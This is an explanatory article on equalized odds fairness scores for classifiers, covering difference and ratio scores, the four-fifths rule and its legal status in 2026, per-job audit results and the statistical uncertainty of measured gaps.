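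A British government test of face-search software produced rates that give a score of almost exactly 90 percent. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the Cognitec algorithm that police use to compare a picture of an unknown person with custody photos on the Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photo was in a reference set of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 for people whose photo was not. It counted a false positive if a search for someone not in the set returned any candidate above the match threshold.

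At a match threshold of 0.80, the TPR was between 98.6 and 99.6 percent in all six groups defined by ethnicity and gender. The FPR was 9.9 percent in searches for Black women and 0.0 percent in searches for White men. These rates give a difference score of 90.1 percent and a ratio score of zero.

A false positive puts at risk the person in the database whose photo wrongly comes up, who usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search image. Police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results. Trained staff must check every match, which may prevent much of the harm but does not change the software's error rates. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm.

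### A ratio score of 90 percent

At a ratio score of 90 percent, the gap between the rates is smaller when the rates are lower. If the higher rate is 100 percent, the gap is 10 percentage points. At 50 percent the gap is 5 points, at 10 percent it is 1 point, and at 1 percent it is a tenth of a point.

A ratio of TPRs can hide a large relative difference in error rates when both TPRs are high. If the TPR is 100 percent in group A and 90 percent in group B, the ratio is 90 percent, yet the classifier accepts every qualified person in group A and rejects one in ten in group B. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) defines equalized odds by comparing false-positive and false-negative rates. Under that definition, the same decisions give a false-negative ratio of 0 percent (0 divided by 10).

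The formula that Yeh and colleagues derived implies that the relative gap (one minus the ratio) is never smaller than the absolute gap. A classifier with a ratio score of 90 percent therefore has a difference score of at least 90 percent, but a difference score of 90 percent is compatible with any ratio score from 0 to 90 percent. Yeh and colleagues argue for ratios mainly because a limit on the relative gap also limits the absolute gap, but not vice versa.

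They also show when the choice between difference and ratio hardly matters. If both groups' rates lie between a and b, and the absolute gap is d, the relative gap must lie between d/b and d/(a + d). The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is one minus the relative gap. For a gap of 10 points and rates between 40 and 70 percent, the ratio is therefore between 80 and 86 percent. For the same gap and rates between 1 and 41 percent, it can be anywhere from 9 to 76 percent. This explains why difference and ratio rose together for accuracy, but not for error rates, in their 1.5 million randomly drawn models.

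*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) makes a similar case for ratios. Doubling every group's error rate doubles the difference between groups but leaves the ratio unchanged, and a small difference can hide a disproportionate harm when errors are rare.

### Ratios of very small rates

Ratios are hardest to interpret when error rates are near zero, which is where Yeh and colleagues most want people to use them. Suppose one classifier has FPRs of 0.1 and 1 percent in two groups, and another has FPRs of 10 and 11 percent. The ratios are 10 and 91 percent, so the ratio score may favor the classifier that makes more false positives in both groups. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST worried about this when it looked for a way to summarize its face recognition tests.

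The same conflict appears in the British police figures. The scores below compare the three ethnic groups in the test (Asian, Black and White) at each match threshold.

| Match threshold | FPR, White | FPR, Black | Difference score | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 51.0% | 60.6% | 22.7% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 23.7% | 78.7% | 10.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 5.5% | 94.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.0% | Undefined (0/0) |

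When the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.80, false positives fell steeply in every group, the difference score rose by 34 points, and the ratio score fell almost to zero. The National Physical Laboratory observes that a higher threshold makes false positives rarer for every group but increases the relative imbalance between groups. For someone whose photo is in the database, 0.80 is clearly the better setting. The ratio score instead measures how evenly the remaining false positives are spread across groups.

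At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software also found fewer of the people it should have found. The TPR was 97.9 percent for Asian subjects and 86.9 percent for Black subjects, and this 11-point gap brought the difference score back below 90 percent. The FPR ratio is undefined because both rates are zero. Yeh and colleagues treat two zero rates as equal, which would make the ratio score 88.8 percent, from the TPRs. When only one group has a rate of zero, the ratio is zero however small the other rate is. Howard and colleagues met the same problem with a measure that divides the highest rate by the lowest, which is undefined when the lowest is zero. They propose a measure based on the Gini coefficient, a standard index of income inequality, partly because it still works when some groups have no errors.

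Very small rates are also hard to measure precisely. The FPR for White subjects at the 0.80 threshold is 0.04 percent, with a standard error just as large, 0.04 percentage points. The test results leave little doubt that their rate was lower, but the ratio of 0.7 percent could easily have been zero or twice as high.

Than accepts that when both rates are tiny, the ratio may reflect "negligible fluctuations", and proposes a floor for the denominator. With a floor of 1 percent, the Black FPR at 0.80 would count as 5.5 times the White rate instead of about 138 times. The floor makes the ratio steadier, but whoever sets it decides which error rates are too small to matter, and that depends on how many people the system judges.

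Health researchers have long argued about the same problem. *Race and Mortality Revisited* observes that as survival improves, relative differences in survival tend to shrink while relative differences in mortality grow. The same can happen to a classifier as it improves. If the hiring company raised its TPRs from 80 and 70 percent to 99 and 95 percent, the ratio of the TPRs would improve from 87.5 to 96 percent. The miss rates would fall from 20 and 30 percent to 1 and 5 percent, so their ratio would worsen from 67 to 20 percent.

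A cross-national study of maternal and child health, *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, found that this is only a tendency, since relative inequality can stay low while mortality falls. It also found that absolute differences depend on the overall level, and are bound to be small when the rates are very low or very high. It therefore makes sense to read either measure alongside the rates themselves. A ratio near zero is worth acting on when it is based on many people, but may be noise when the lower rate is based on one or two errors.

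### From gaps to numbers of people

The FPR gap multiplied by the number of actual negatives in the group with the higher FPR gives the number of additional false positives in that group, compared with what it would have had at the other group's rate. Similarly, the TPR gap multiplied by the number of actual positives in the group with the lower TPR gives that group's additional false negatives.

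Suppose a benefits agency screens 101,000 claims from one group, 100,000 honest and 1,000 fraudulent, and a positive prediction flags a claim as fraud. If the group's FPR is 10 points higher than another group's, the agency wrongly flags 10,000 more honest claims than it would at the other group's rate, whether the rates are 11 and 1 percent or 50 and 40 percent. If instead the group's TPR is 10 points lower, the agency misses 100 more fraudulent claims. Either gap alone gives a difference score of 90 percent.

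The hiring classifier has the same gap in both rates, but the numbers of people affected again differ. The company accepts 80 more of the 800 unqualified applicants in group B than it would at group A's rates, and rejects 20 more of the 200 qualified ones. The 20 rejections may be more serious, because those people lose a job they should have been offered.

How many extra false positives a ratio score of 90 percent represents depends on how high the false positive rates are. Per 100,000 actual negatives, rates of 45 and 50 percent differ by 5,000 false positives, while rates of 0.9 and 1 percent differ by 100. A large relative gap can therefore affect fewer people than a small one. *The impact of alcohol taxation increase on all-cause mortality inequalities in Lithuania* notes that a ratio of 1.8 for a rare cause of death may matter less to public health than a ratio of 1.2 for a common one.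 With the same ratios for false positive rates, going from 0.5 to 0.9 percent adds 400 errors per 100,000 actual negatives, and going from 20 to 24 percent adds 4,000.

A tiny gap can also affect many people if the system is used often enough. In the NIST data, one algorithm's false match rate ranged from 0.001 percent in one group to about 0.05 percent in another. A difference score based on these rates alone would be 99.95 percent, but ten million comparisons between different people would produce about 100 false matches at the lower rate and 5,000 at the higher one.

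These conversions are impossible if a developer publishes only ratios. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) describes a classifier whose positive predictions lead to adverse action, and reports that the FPR was 5.3 times as high for one group as for everyone outside it, and 2.18 times as high for another. The paper omits the rates themselves because they are sensitive. A ratio of 5.3 could come from rates of 0.1 and 0.53 percent, a difference of 430 false positives per 100,000 actual negatives, or from rates of 10 and 53 percent, a difference of 43,000.

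### Perfect scores for useless classifiers

A company satisfies equalized odds exactly if it accepts everyone or rejects everyone, which Hardt and colleagues acknowledge as trivial solutions. It also satisfies the criterion if it tosses a fair coin for each applicant and accepts on heads. Every applicant then has a 50 percent chance of acceptance, regardless of group or qualifications, so the TPR and FPR are both 50 percent in each group, apart from luck in the tosses. A weighted coin also works if the company uses the same weighting for everyone.

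| Rule applied to the 2,000 applicants | Correct decisions | Difference score | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Reject everyone | 65% | 100% | Undefined (0/0) |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% on average | 100% | 100% |
| Hiring classifier | 81.5% | 90% | 50% |

The only useful rule in the table has the lowest score. Howard and colleagues describe an equivalent useless rule for face recognition, which declares that no two photos ever match. Every group then has a false match rate of zero and a false non-match rate of 100 percent.

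A useless classifier can even be the most accurate one that passes. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this happens for some populations when the available information does not settle who is qualified. One of its examples, scaled to 800 applicants, has two groups of 400. In one group, 300 people share a feature, and slightly more of them are unqualified (165) than qualified (135). All other applicants, in both groups, are more likely to be qualified than unqualified.

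The most accurate classifier rejects those 300 people and accepts everyone else. It is right 69 percent of the time, but its TPR is 36 percent in their group and 100 percent in the other. No classifier with equal TPRs is more accurate than accepting all 800 applicants, which is right 65 percent of the time. Equalized odds also requires equal TPRs, so no classifier that satisfies it can be right more than 65 percent of the time here.

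The example is extreme, and a population like this may be uncommon. But it means an improved fairness score is not enough to show that a classifier has improved. A developer can raise the difference score by making the classifier less informative, until its decisions in every group are close to a coin toss.

### Figures to ask for beside the score

Scores labeled "equalized odds" can come from different formulas, and even from different rates. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) uses the name for equality of TPRs alone and calls the full requirement "equality of opportunity". By that definition, the hiring classifier with more lenient screening in group B would score 100 percent, because its TPR is 80 percent in both groups, even though its FPRs are 10 and 30 percent.

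NIST's *FRTE Demographics* is a good model for publishing such results. For each face recognition algorithm, it lists the lowest and highest false match rate in any demographic group next to the ratio between them and several other summaries, and it does the same for false non-matches. Anyone who receives a single fairness score can ask for similar detail:

- The exact formula, with the groups and the rates it compares.
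- The TPR and the FPR of every group, so that the reader can see who is worse off and how common the errors are.
- The number of actual positives and actual negatives in every group. These convert gaps into people, and they also expose comparisons based on very few cases, which *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) found to be unstable.
- Both the difference and the ratio for each rate. *Measuring health inequalities in the context of sustainable development goals* treats calculating both as part of any robust analysis of health inequality.
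- The share of correct decisions, next to the share that accepting everyone or rejecting everyone would achieve.
- A margin of error for each rate.

If the publisher will release only one thing, the confusion matrix for each group is the most useful. With two groups that is eight counts, and a reader can calculate everything else on the list from them, including an approximate margin of error.

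## Why are 80 or 90 percent used as pass marks?

A pass mark is the score above which a developer or auditor declares a classifier fair. The 80 percent mark comes from a guideline that US agencies adopted in the 1970s to decide which employers to investigate. That figure was a compromise, and it applies to the share of applicants an employer selects, not to error rates. The 90 percent mark corresponds to a convention in fairness software that accepts any gap within 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The origin of the 0.1 limit is unclear.

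### The four-fifths rule

Under the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages one group without good reason, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate (EEOC, 2024). The group's rate divided by the highest rate is called the impact ratio.

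The hiring classifier accepts 30 percent of group B and 45 percent of group A, so its impact ratio of 67 percent is below the pass mark. The table compares this test with equalized odds for the same variants as before.

| Decisions in group B | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Difference score | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 66.7% | Below the mark | 90% | 50% |
| Same error rates as group A | 53.3% | Below the mark | 100% | 100% |
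| More lenient screening | 88.9% | Above the mark | 80% | 33.3% |
| Lottery for 450 places | 100% | Above the mark | 65% | 22.2% |

The impact ratio and the difference score rank the four classifiers in opposite orders. The classifier that satisfies equalized odds has the worst impact ratio, because fewer people in group B are qualified. An 80 percent pass mark for selection rates therefore does not justify an 80 percent pass mark for error rates.

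The rule also has exceptions. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if a special recruiting program brought in unusual applicants, or if the difference rests on small numbers. For example, if a company accepts 9 of 20 people from one group and 6 of 20 from another, the impact ratio is 67 percent, but accepting two more people from the second group would raise it to 89 percent.

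An employer that falls below 80 percent has not necessarily broken the law. Under the guidelines, the employer can justify the procedure by validating it, for instance by showing that its results predict job performance. In the official *Questions and Answers* (1979) on the guidelines, the agencies called the figure a rule of thumb that "is not intended as a legal definition".

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the rule to California in 1972 but finds no official explanation for the 80 percent threshold. According to one account of a meeting they held, the people who wrote the California guidance wanted a statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff could not have carried one out. The group settled on 80 percent to "split the middle" between a camp that wanted 70 and a camp that wanted 90. Federal officials also needed a quick test, because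 the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year in the late 1970s.

Statistical testing has since become much easier, and Watkins and Chen report that courts now give it more weight than the four-fifths rule. They cite a recent case in which a federal court decided that meeting the rule was not enough to defeat a claim of disparate impact.

### How the rule moved into machine learning

The version that computer scientists use comes from a 2015 definition by Feldman and colleagues, which Watkins and Chen quote. It holds that a dataset "has disparate impact" if

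Pr(selected | minority) ÷ Pr(selected | majority) ≤ 0.8

This turns what the guidelines treat as a piece of evidence into a conclusion, and it omits their exceptions. It also always divides by the majority's rate, whereas the guidelines divide by the highest rate. If a company selected 60 percent of minority applicants and 40 percent of majority applicants, the formula would give 150 percent and raise no concern. The guidelines' ratio would be 40/60, or 67 percent.

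Watkins and Chen object that the formula replaces a whole legal analysis with one of its parts. Before comparing rates, a court has to decide which population is relevant. In a case about women firefighters in Brooklyn, for example, that might be Brooklyn's or all of New York City's. The plaintiff must also link the disparity to a particular policy, and the employer can then argue that the policy is necessary to the business. The rule has not spread to other areas of discrimination law and does not appear in US fair-lending regulations.

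Fairlearn's user guide, which cites this paper, makes the same objection. It says people often compute the ratio of selection rates and call a model fair if the result exceeds 80 percent for every group. It argues that this rule has no validity outside US federal employment law, and that passing it can give developers an unjustified feeling of legal safety. It recommends starting from the harms a system could do to people and choosing measurements to match.

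### The 0.1 convention

Holistic AI, a London company, publishes an open-source library for measuring bias. According to the documentation for its function *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff*, a result between −0.1 and 0.1 "is considered acceptable". The page gives no reason for that range. A violation of 0.1, or 10 percentage points, corresponds to a score of 90 percent (100 minus 10).

This function computes the signed average gap, in which opposite differences in TPR and FPR cancel. In the documentation's ten-person example, one group has a TPR of 100 percent and an FPR of 0 percent, and the other has a TPR of 67 percent and an FPR of 100 percent. The function returns −0.33, which would make the score 67 percent, but the difference score is zero, the worst possible value. A limit of 0.1 on the signed average is therefore much weaker than a limit of 0.1 on the larger gap.

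The 0.1 limit and the 80 percent ratio also conflict. A gap of 10 percentage points equals a ratio of 80 percent only when the higher rate is 50 percent. The ratio is stricter than the gap limit when errors are rare and more lenient when they are common.

The Uniform Guidelines, New York City's law on hiring audits and the EU AI Act do not require any particular equalized odds score. A developer who claims that 90 percent meets an official standard should be able to name the standard and the formula it prescribes.

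### What the law requires in late 2026

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to get an independent bias audit of automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotions. Auditors must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, note that the law does not specify a pass mark. They use 80 percent in their analysis, but acknowledge that no way of choosing a pass mark is perfect.

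Even without a pass mark, an audit's result depends on the formula. For tools that give each candidate a numerical score, the city proposed comparing the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi and colleagues show that this can miss large differences among top candidates. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with an average of 50, but standard deviations of 5 and 15. Half of each group scores above the overall median of 50, so the impact ratio is 100 percent. But if the employer accepts only people who score above 65, it accepts about 16 percent of the group with the wider spread and 0.1 percent of the other.

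The team also examined ten models from a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates and used 50 out of 100 as its cutoff. They compared the median test with the actual cutoff for each model, once for gender and once for ethnicity. In 4 of the 20 comparisons, the two methods disagreed about whether a group fell below 80 percent, and in 3 of those only the actual cutoff showed the disparity.

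The law has had limited effect so far. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

The EU AI Act sets no numerical limit on differences between groups and leaves technical details to European standards. It classes most recruitment systems as high-risk, so their providers must manage risks and examine their data for possible bias. Bommasani and colleagues expected these requirements to apply from August 2, 2026, although the European Commission had proposed in late 2025 to postpone them.

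The US federal government is abandoning disparate-impact enforcement. In 2023 agencies were still applying the doctrine to software, and the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* explained how the federal ban on employment discrimination might apply to AI selection tools. President Trump ordered a change of policy in 2025. That December, the Justice Department effectively ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money (CBS News, *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*).

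In June 2026 the Justice Department turned to Title VII, the employment law behind the four-fifths rule. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's rules on validating selection procedures are unlawful. The department argues that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the opinion would also require employees to trace a particular disparity to a particular policy and show that another policy would serve the employer just as well.

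Other agencies have taken similar steps. NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* reports that the Office of Personnel Management deleted references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules, effective July 31. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate impact cases.

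The EEOC plans to withdraw the part of the guidelines that contains the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a projected final decision in November 2026, which would take effect in January 2027, though such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the withdrawal is close and that the proposal is at the White House for review.

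Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal Title VII. According to the National Law Review, workers and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, while employers would lose the official method for defending their tests. A pending lawsuit, Mobley v. Workday, challenges a major vendor's screening software. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law.

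*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) disputes the department's reasoning. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, argues that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact, so an employer may keep a test that measures what the job requires if no less discriminatory alternative exists. Burrows also argues that the doctrine gives companies a reason to check that their AI tools work. The two sides disagree partly about how employers behave. If defending a valid test is expensive, an employer may instead adjust its hiring until the ratio passes, and the department objects to that pressure.

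### A vendor that passed overall but not job by job

The hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues shows how a good overall ratio can hide poor results for individual jobs. Their data came from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The classifier recommended every applicant who scored above 0.5.

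The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, the classifiers recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio among these groups is therefore 90 percent, well above the four-fifths mark. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also pooled the positions and found no problem.

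The new study tested each position separately because, under US guidelines, discrimination is assessed job by job. It counted a position as having adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 80 percent and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 90.1% | 91.4% |
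| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Share of those positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Additional recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Without the correction, the shares of positions with adverse impact would be 17.6 and 8.5 percent. Adverse impact may be more extensive than the table shows, because about 60 percent of applicants did not report their race and the study left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported it. These disparities arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

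The study compared its results with the company's own earlier analysis, not a formal audit, although press coverage said the tool had passed its audit. The problem could still affect formal audits, because New York City's guidance allows a vendor to pool data from several employers. The study measured only selection rates, so it does not show how many rejected applicants were qualified.

Pooling can hide unequal error rates in the same way. Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs, each with 100 qualified applicants from group A and 100 from group B. If the TPRs for groups A and B are 90 and 60 percent for one job and 60 and 90 percent for the other, the pooled TPR is 75 percent for both groups, even though each job has a 30-point gap.

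### Arguments for and against a fixed mark

A fixed pass mark lets regulators and buyers judge many systems by the same rule. Developers can also build it into their software, so that a low-scoring model can't be used until someone has reviewed it. If the mark is set before the test, a developer who misses it has to explain why, and can't simply call the result good enough. New York's law, by contrast, sets no pass mark, so an employer can meet its audit requirement with an impact ratio of 50 percent.

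The main objection to a fixed pass mark is that it is unrelated to harm. A score of 90 percent can mean a hundred extra errors or ten thousand, and those errors may be trivial or ruinous. It makes little sense to require the same score from a tool that sends out discount vouchers and one that flags people for fraud.

A pass mark can also lead a company to stop improving its classifier once it reaches 80 or 90 percent. The Uniform Guidelines partly encourage this, because agencies will usually not examine the individual steps of an employer's selection process if the whole process passes, even if one step has an adverse impact. But under the same guidelines, an employer choosing between equally valid procedures should use the one with less adverse impact, which is a reason to keep looking for improvements.

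Developers can also choose a scoring rule under which their classifier passes. With a pass mark of 80 percent, the hiring classifier passes under five of the seven scoring rules compared earlier and fails under the ratio score and the mean of the two ratios. To prevent this, an organization should fix the scoring rule, the groups and the decision threshold before anyone sees the results. It should also decide whether to test each job separately.

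These objections are much stronger against a mark used to certify fairness than against one used to trigger an investigation, as the four-fifths rule originally was. A crude mark can help investigators decide where to look first, as long as a pass does not rule out further questions.

### Setting a mark from the costs of errors

An organization can set a better-justified mark by deciding how much additional harm to a group it would tolerate, then working back to the gap that would cause it:

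largest acceptable gap = tolerable additional harm ÷ (people exposed to the error × harm per error)

Suppose the company using the hiring classifier estimates that wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant costs that person $2,000 on average, in lost pay and a longer job search. The company will tolerate at most $10,000 of additional harm for every 1,000 applicants from group B, of whom 200 are qualified. The largest acceptable TPR gap is then 10,000 ÷ (200 × 2,000), or 2.5 percentage points. The actual gap of 10 points causes 20 additional wrongful rejections and $40,000 of harm, four times the limit, so the classifier fails despite its difference score of 90 percent.

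The allowable gap depends on how many people are exposed to the error. If 500 of the 1,000 applicants were qualified, tolerating the same number of additional errors would allow a gap of only 1 point. A benefits agency that checks 100,000 honest claims and will tolerate 200 additional false accusations can allow an FPR gap of 0.2 points, or a score of 99.8 percent.

The TPR and the FPR need separate pass marks when their errors cause different harms. In hiring, a wrongful rejection mainly harms the applicant, while much of the harm from a wrongful acceptance falls on the employer. The standard difference score treats a 10-point gap in the TPR as just as bad as one in the FPR. Fairlearn therefore suggests using equalized odds when true and false positives matter about equally.

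People will still disagree about how harmful an error is and how much additional harm is tolerable, but this method makes the assumptions visible so that the people affected can challenge them. The organization also needs to set a maximum for each error rate, because deciding by coin toss gives every group the same error rates and would pass any mark based only on gaps between groups.

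## How certain is a measured score?

A measured score varies from one sample of people to another. The hiring classifier's difference score of 90 percent comes from 2,000 applicants, and its true score, the one it would get with unlimited applicants of the same kind, could plausibly be from 82 to 94 percent. With only 200 applicants, even a classifier that satisfies equalized odds exactly would score about 90 percent on average.

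Hardt and colleagues treated the rates as known, reasoning that analysts can estimate them very accurately from samples when groups and labels are reasonably well balanced. Auditors can't do the same, because the groups they care about are often small.

### The smallest group of relevant people

Only a group's actual positives count towards its TPR, and only its actual negatives count towards its FPR. The hiring company has 1,000 applicants from group B, but it estimates that group's TPR from just 200 qualified people. The standard error, which measures how much a gap typically varies from sample to sample, is

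√[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people used to calculate them. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. If the company repeated the test many times with new applicants, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true gap.

| Gap of 10 points | Standard error | 95% interval |
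|---|---|---|
| TPR, 2,000 applicants | 3.7 points | 3 to 17 points |
| FPR, 2,000 applicants | 1.9 points | 6 to 14 points |
| TPR, 200 applicants | 11.7 points | −13 to 33 points |
| FPR, 200 applicants | 6.2 points | −2 to 22 points |

With a tenth of the data, both intervals include zero, so the company could no longer tell which group has the higher rate.

The margin of error for the TPR gap depends most on the smaller n. If the company doubled the number of qualified people from group A, it would shrink only from 7.3 to 6.8 points. Doubling the number from group B would cut it to 5.7.

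The difference score depends on the larger gap, so its range has to allow for error in both. Widening each gap's interval to 97.5 percent gives at least 95 percent confidence that both intervals contain the true gaps. The TPR gap is then between 1.7 and 18.3 points and the FPR gap between 5.6 and 14.4, so the larger gap is between 5.6 and 18.3 points and the difference score is between 82 and 94 percent. The ratio score is no more certain, since the FPR ratio of 50 percent has a 95 percent interval of roughly 37 to 67 percent.

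Measuring a small gap precisely takes a lot of data. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) simulated a classifier with true positive rates of 95 percent in one group and 90 percent in the other. The smaller group made up 20 percent of the data, and 20 percent of each group were actual positives. An analyst would need at least 96,000 labeled people for a 95 percent chance of measuring the 5-point gap to within 1 point, and only 3,840 of them would be actual positives from the smaller group. The test sets in the paper's own experiments were much smaller, with about 10,000 people in the Adult census data and about 2,000 in one of the COMPAS datasets.

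### Why fair classifiers look unfair

Sampling error also pushes measured gaps upward. Suppose the true TPR is 80 percent in both groups, and the company tests 50 qualified people from group A and 20 from group B. Over many such tests, chance would sometimes favor one group and sometimes the other, so the signed gap would average zero. But the score uses the absolute gap, which can't be negative and would average about 8 points.

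Sampling error in the FPR gap can lower the measured score further. If the true FPR is 10 percent in both groups, and the sample includes 50 unqualified people from group A and 80 from group B, the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps averages about 9.5 points. The company would then measure, on average, a difference score of about 90 percent for a classifier whose true score is 100 percent.

The measured gap between the highest and lowest rate grows with the number of groups, even if the classifier treats them all alike, because there are more chances for one group to come out unusually high and another unusually low. In the table, 500 qualified applicants are split equally among groups that all have a true TPR of 80 percent.

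| Groups | Qualified people in each | Average TPR gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 3 points |
| 5 | 100 | 9 points |
| 10 | 50 | 17 points |
| 20 | 25 | 30 points |

Other ways of summarizing many groups have the same bias. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people divided equally among 5 to 150 groups, and all six measures they tested overstated the true disparity. This bias makes comparisons between attributes misleading. If a company sorts people into 15 age groups and 40 language groups, it may conclude that its classifier is less fair by language than by age even when the true disparities are the same.

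### Removing the bias

Lum and colleagues propose measuring disparity by the variance of the groups' rates, because its bias has a simple formula:

average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Sampling noise inflates the measured variance between groups' rates. An analyst can correct for this by estimating each group's standard error and subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured variance. In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true rate of 80 percent, so any measured difference between them is noise. The uncorrected variance still corresponds to a typical spread of 5.7 percentage points between groups.

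The correction fails if the analyst uses the bootstrap, a popular way to get confidence intervals. The bootstrap draws many new samples, with replacement, from the people already in the data and records how much the result varies. The original sample already contains sampling error, and each redraw adds more. Lum and colleagues therefore derived a "double-corrected" estimate that subtracts both. Using 1,000 simulated datasets per row, they checked how often each 95 percent bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

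| 100 simulated groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true rate, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same true rate, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different true rates, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different true rates, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

On the Adult data, the uncorrected intervals suggested a clear disparity in true positive rate between racial groups and between age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both. The smallest of the eight age groups contained only 0.1 percent of the test set.

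This method corrects the variance but not the difference score, so a measured 90 percent is still biased. For two groups, a simpler precaution is to bootstrap the signed gap. The absolute gap is above zero in almost every redraw, so an interval for it will almost never include zero, even if the classifier is fair.

### Showing that a gap is small

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the measured one if the true gap were zero. By convention, analysts call a gap significant if this would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The hiring classifier's TPR gap of 10 points is significant with 2,000 applicants but not with 200. A company that treats "no significant gap" as a pass can therefore improve its chances of passing by testing the classifier on fewer applicants.

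Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that significance tests cannot provide positive evidence of fairness. A test can miss a serious gap in a small sample, and in a large enough sample it flags any nonzero gap, however harmless.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance unless the data show otherwise. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes the standard version, which uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction of the gap. At the 5 percent level, this is the same as checking that a 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the tolerance. The analyst must fix the tolerance before the test.

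Huang and Hooker recommend three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. In the table, the hiring classifier passes if the whole 90 percent interval is within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it.

| Tolerance | TPR gap (interval 4 to 16 points) | FPR gap (interval 7 to 13 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Insufficient information | Fail |
| 10 points | Insufficient information | Insufficient information |
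| 15 points | Insufficient information | Pass |
| 20 points | Pass | Pass |

With this many applicants, the measured TPR gap must be below about 4 points to show that the true gap is below 10. The company therefore needs a measured score above about 96 percent to show that its true score is above 90.

Some audits instead assume that the gap is within the tolerance until the data show otherwise, as does a test in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026). With a tolerance of 5 points, such a test would not flag the hiring classifier's TPR gap, although the data are compatible with a gap three times as large. This approach may be reasonable for an investigator deciding whom to accuse, but passing such a test is weak support for a company's claim that its product is fair.

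Anterior, a company that automates the approval of medical treatments for insurers, audited its own system by comparing the system's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026, *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*). The audit set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for differences in error rates between groups. For sex, the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to 0.7 points, well within the tolerance.

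Race was harder to assess because the records stated it in only 920 cases. The interval of −4.8 to 3.7 points was just within 5 points of zero, but it extended beyond that range after adjustment for the type of treatment and other characteristics. The test also had only a 51 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Selvaraj and colleagues rightly called the result inconclusive.

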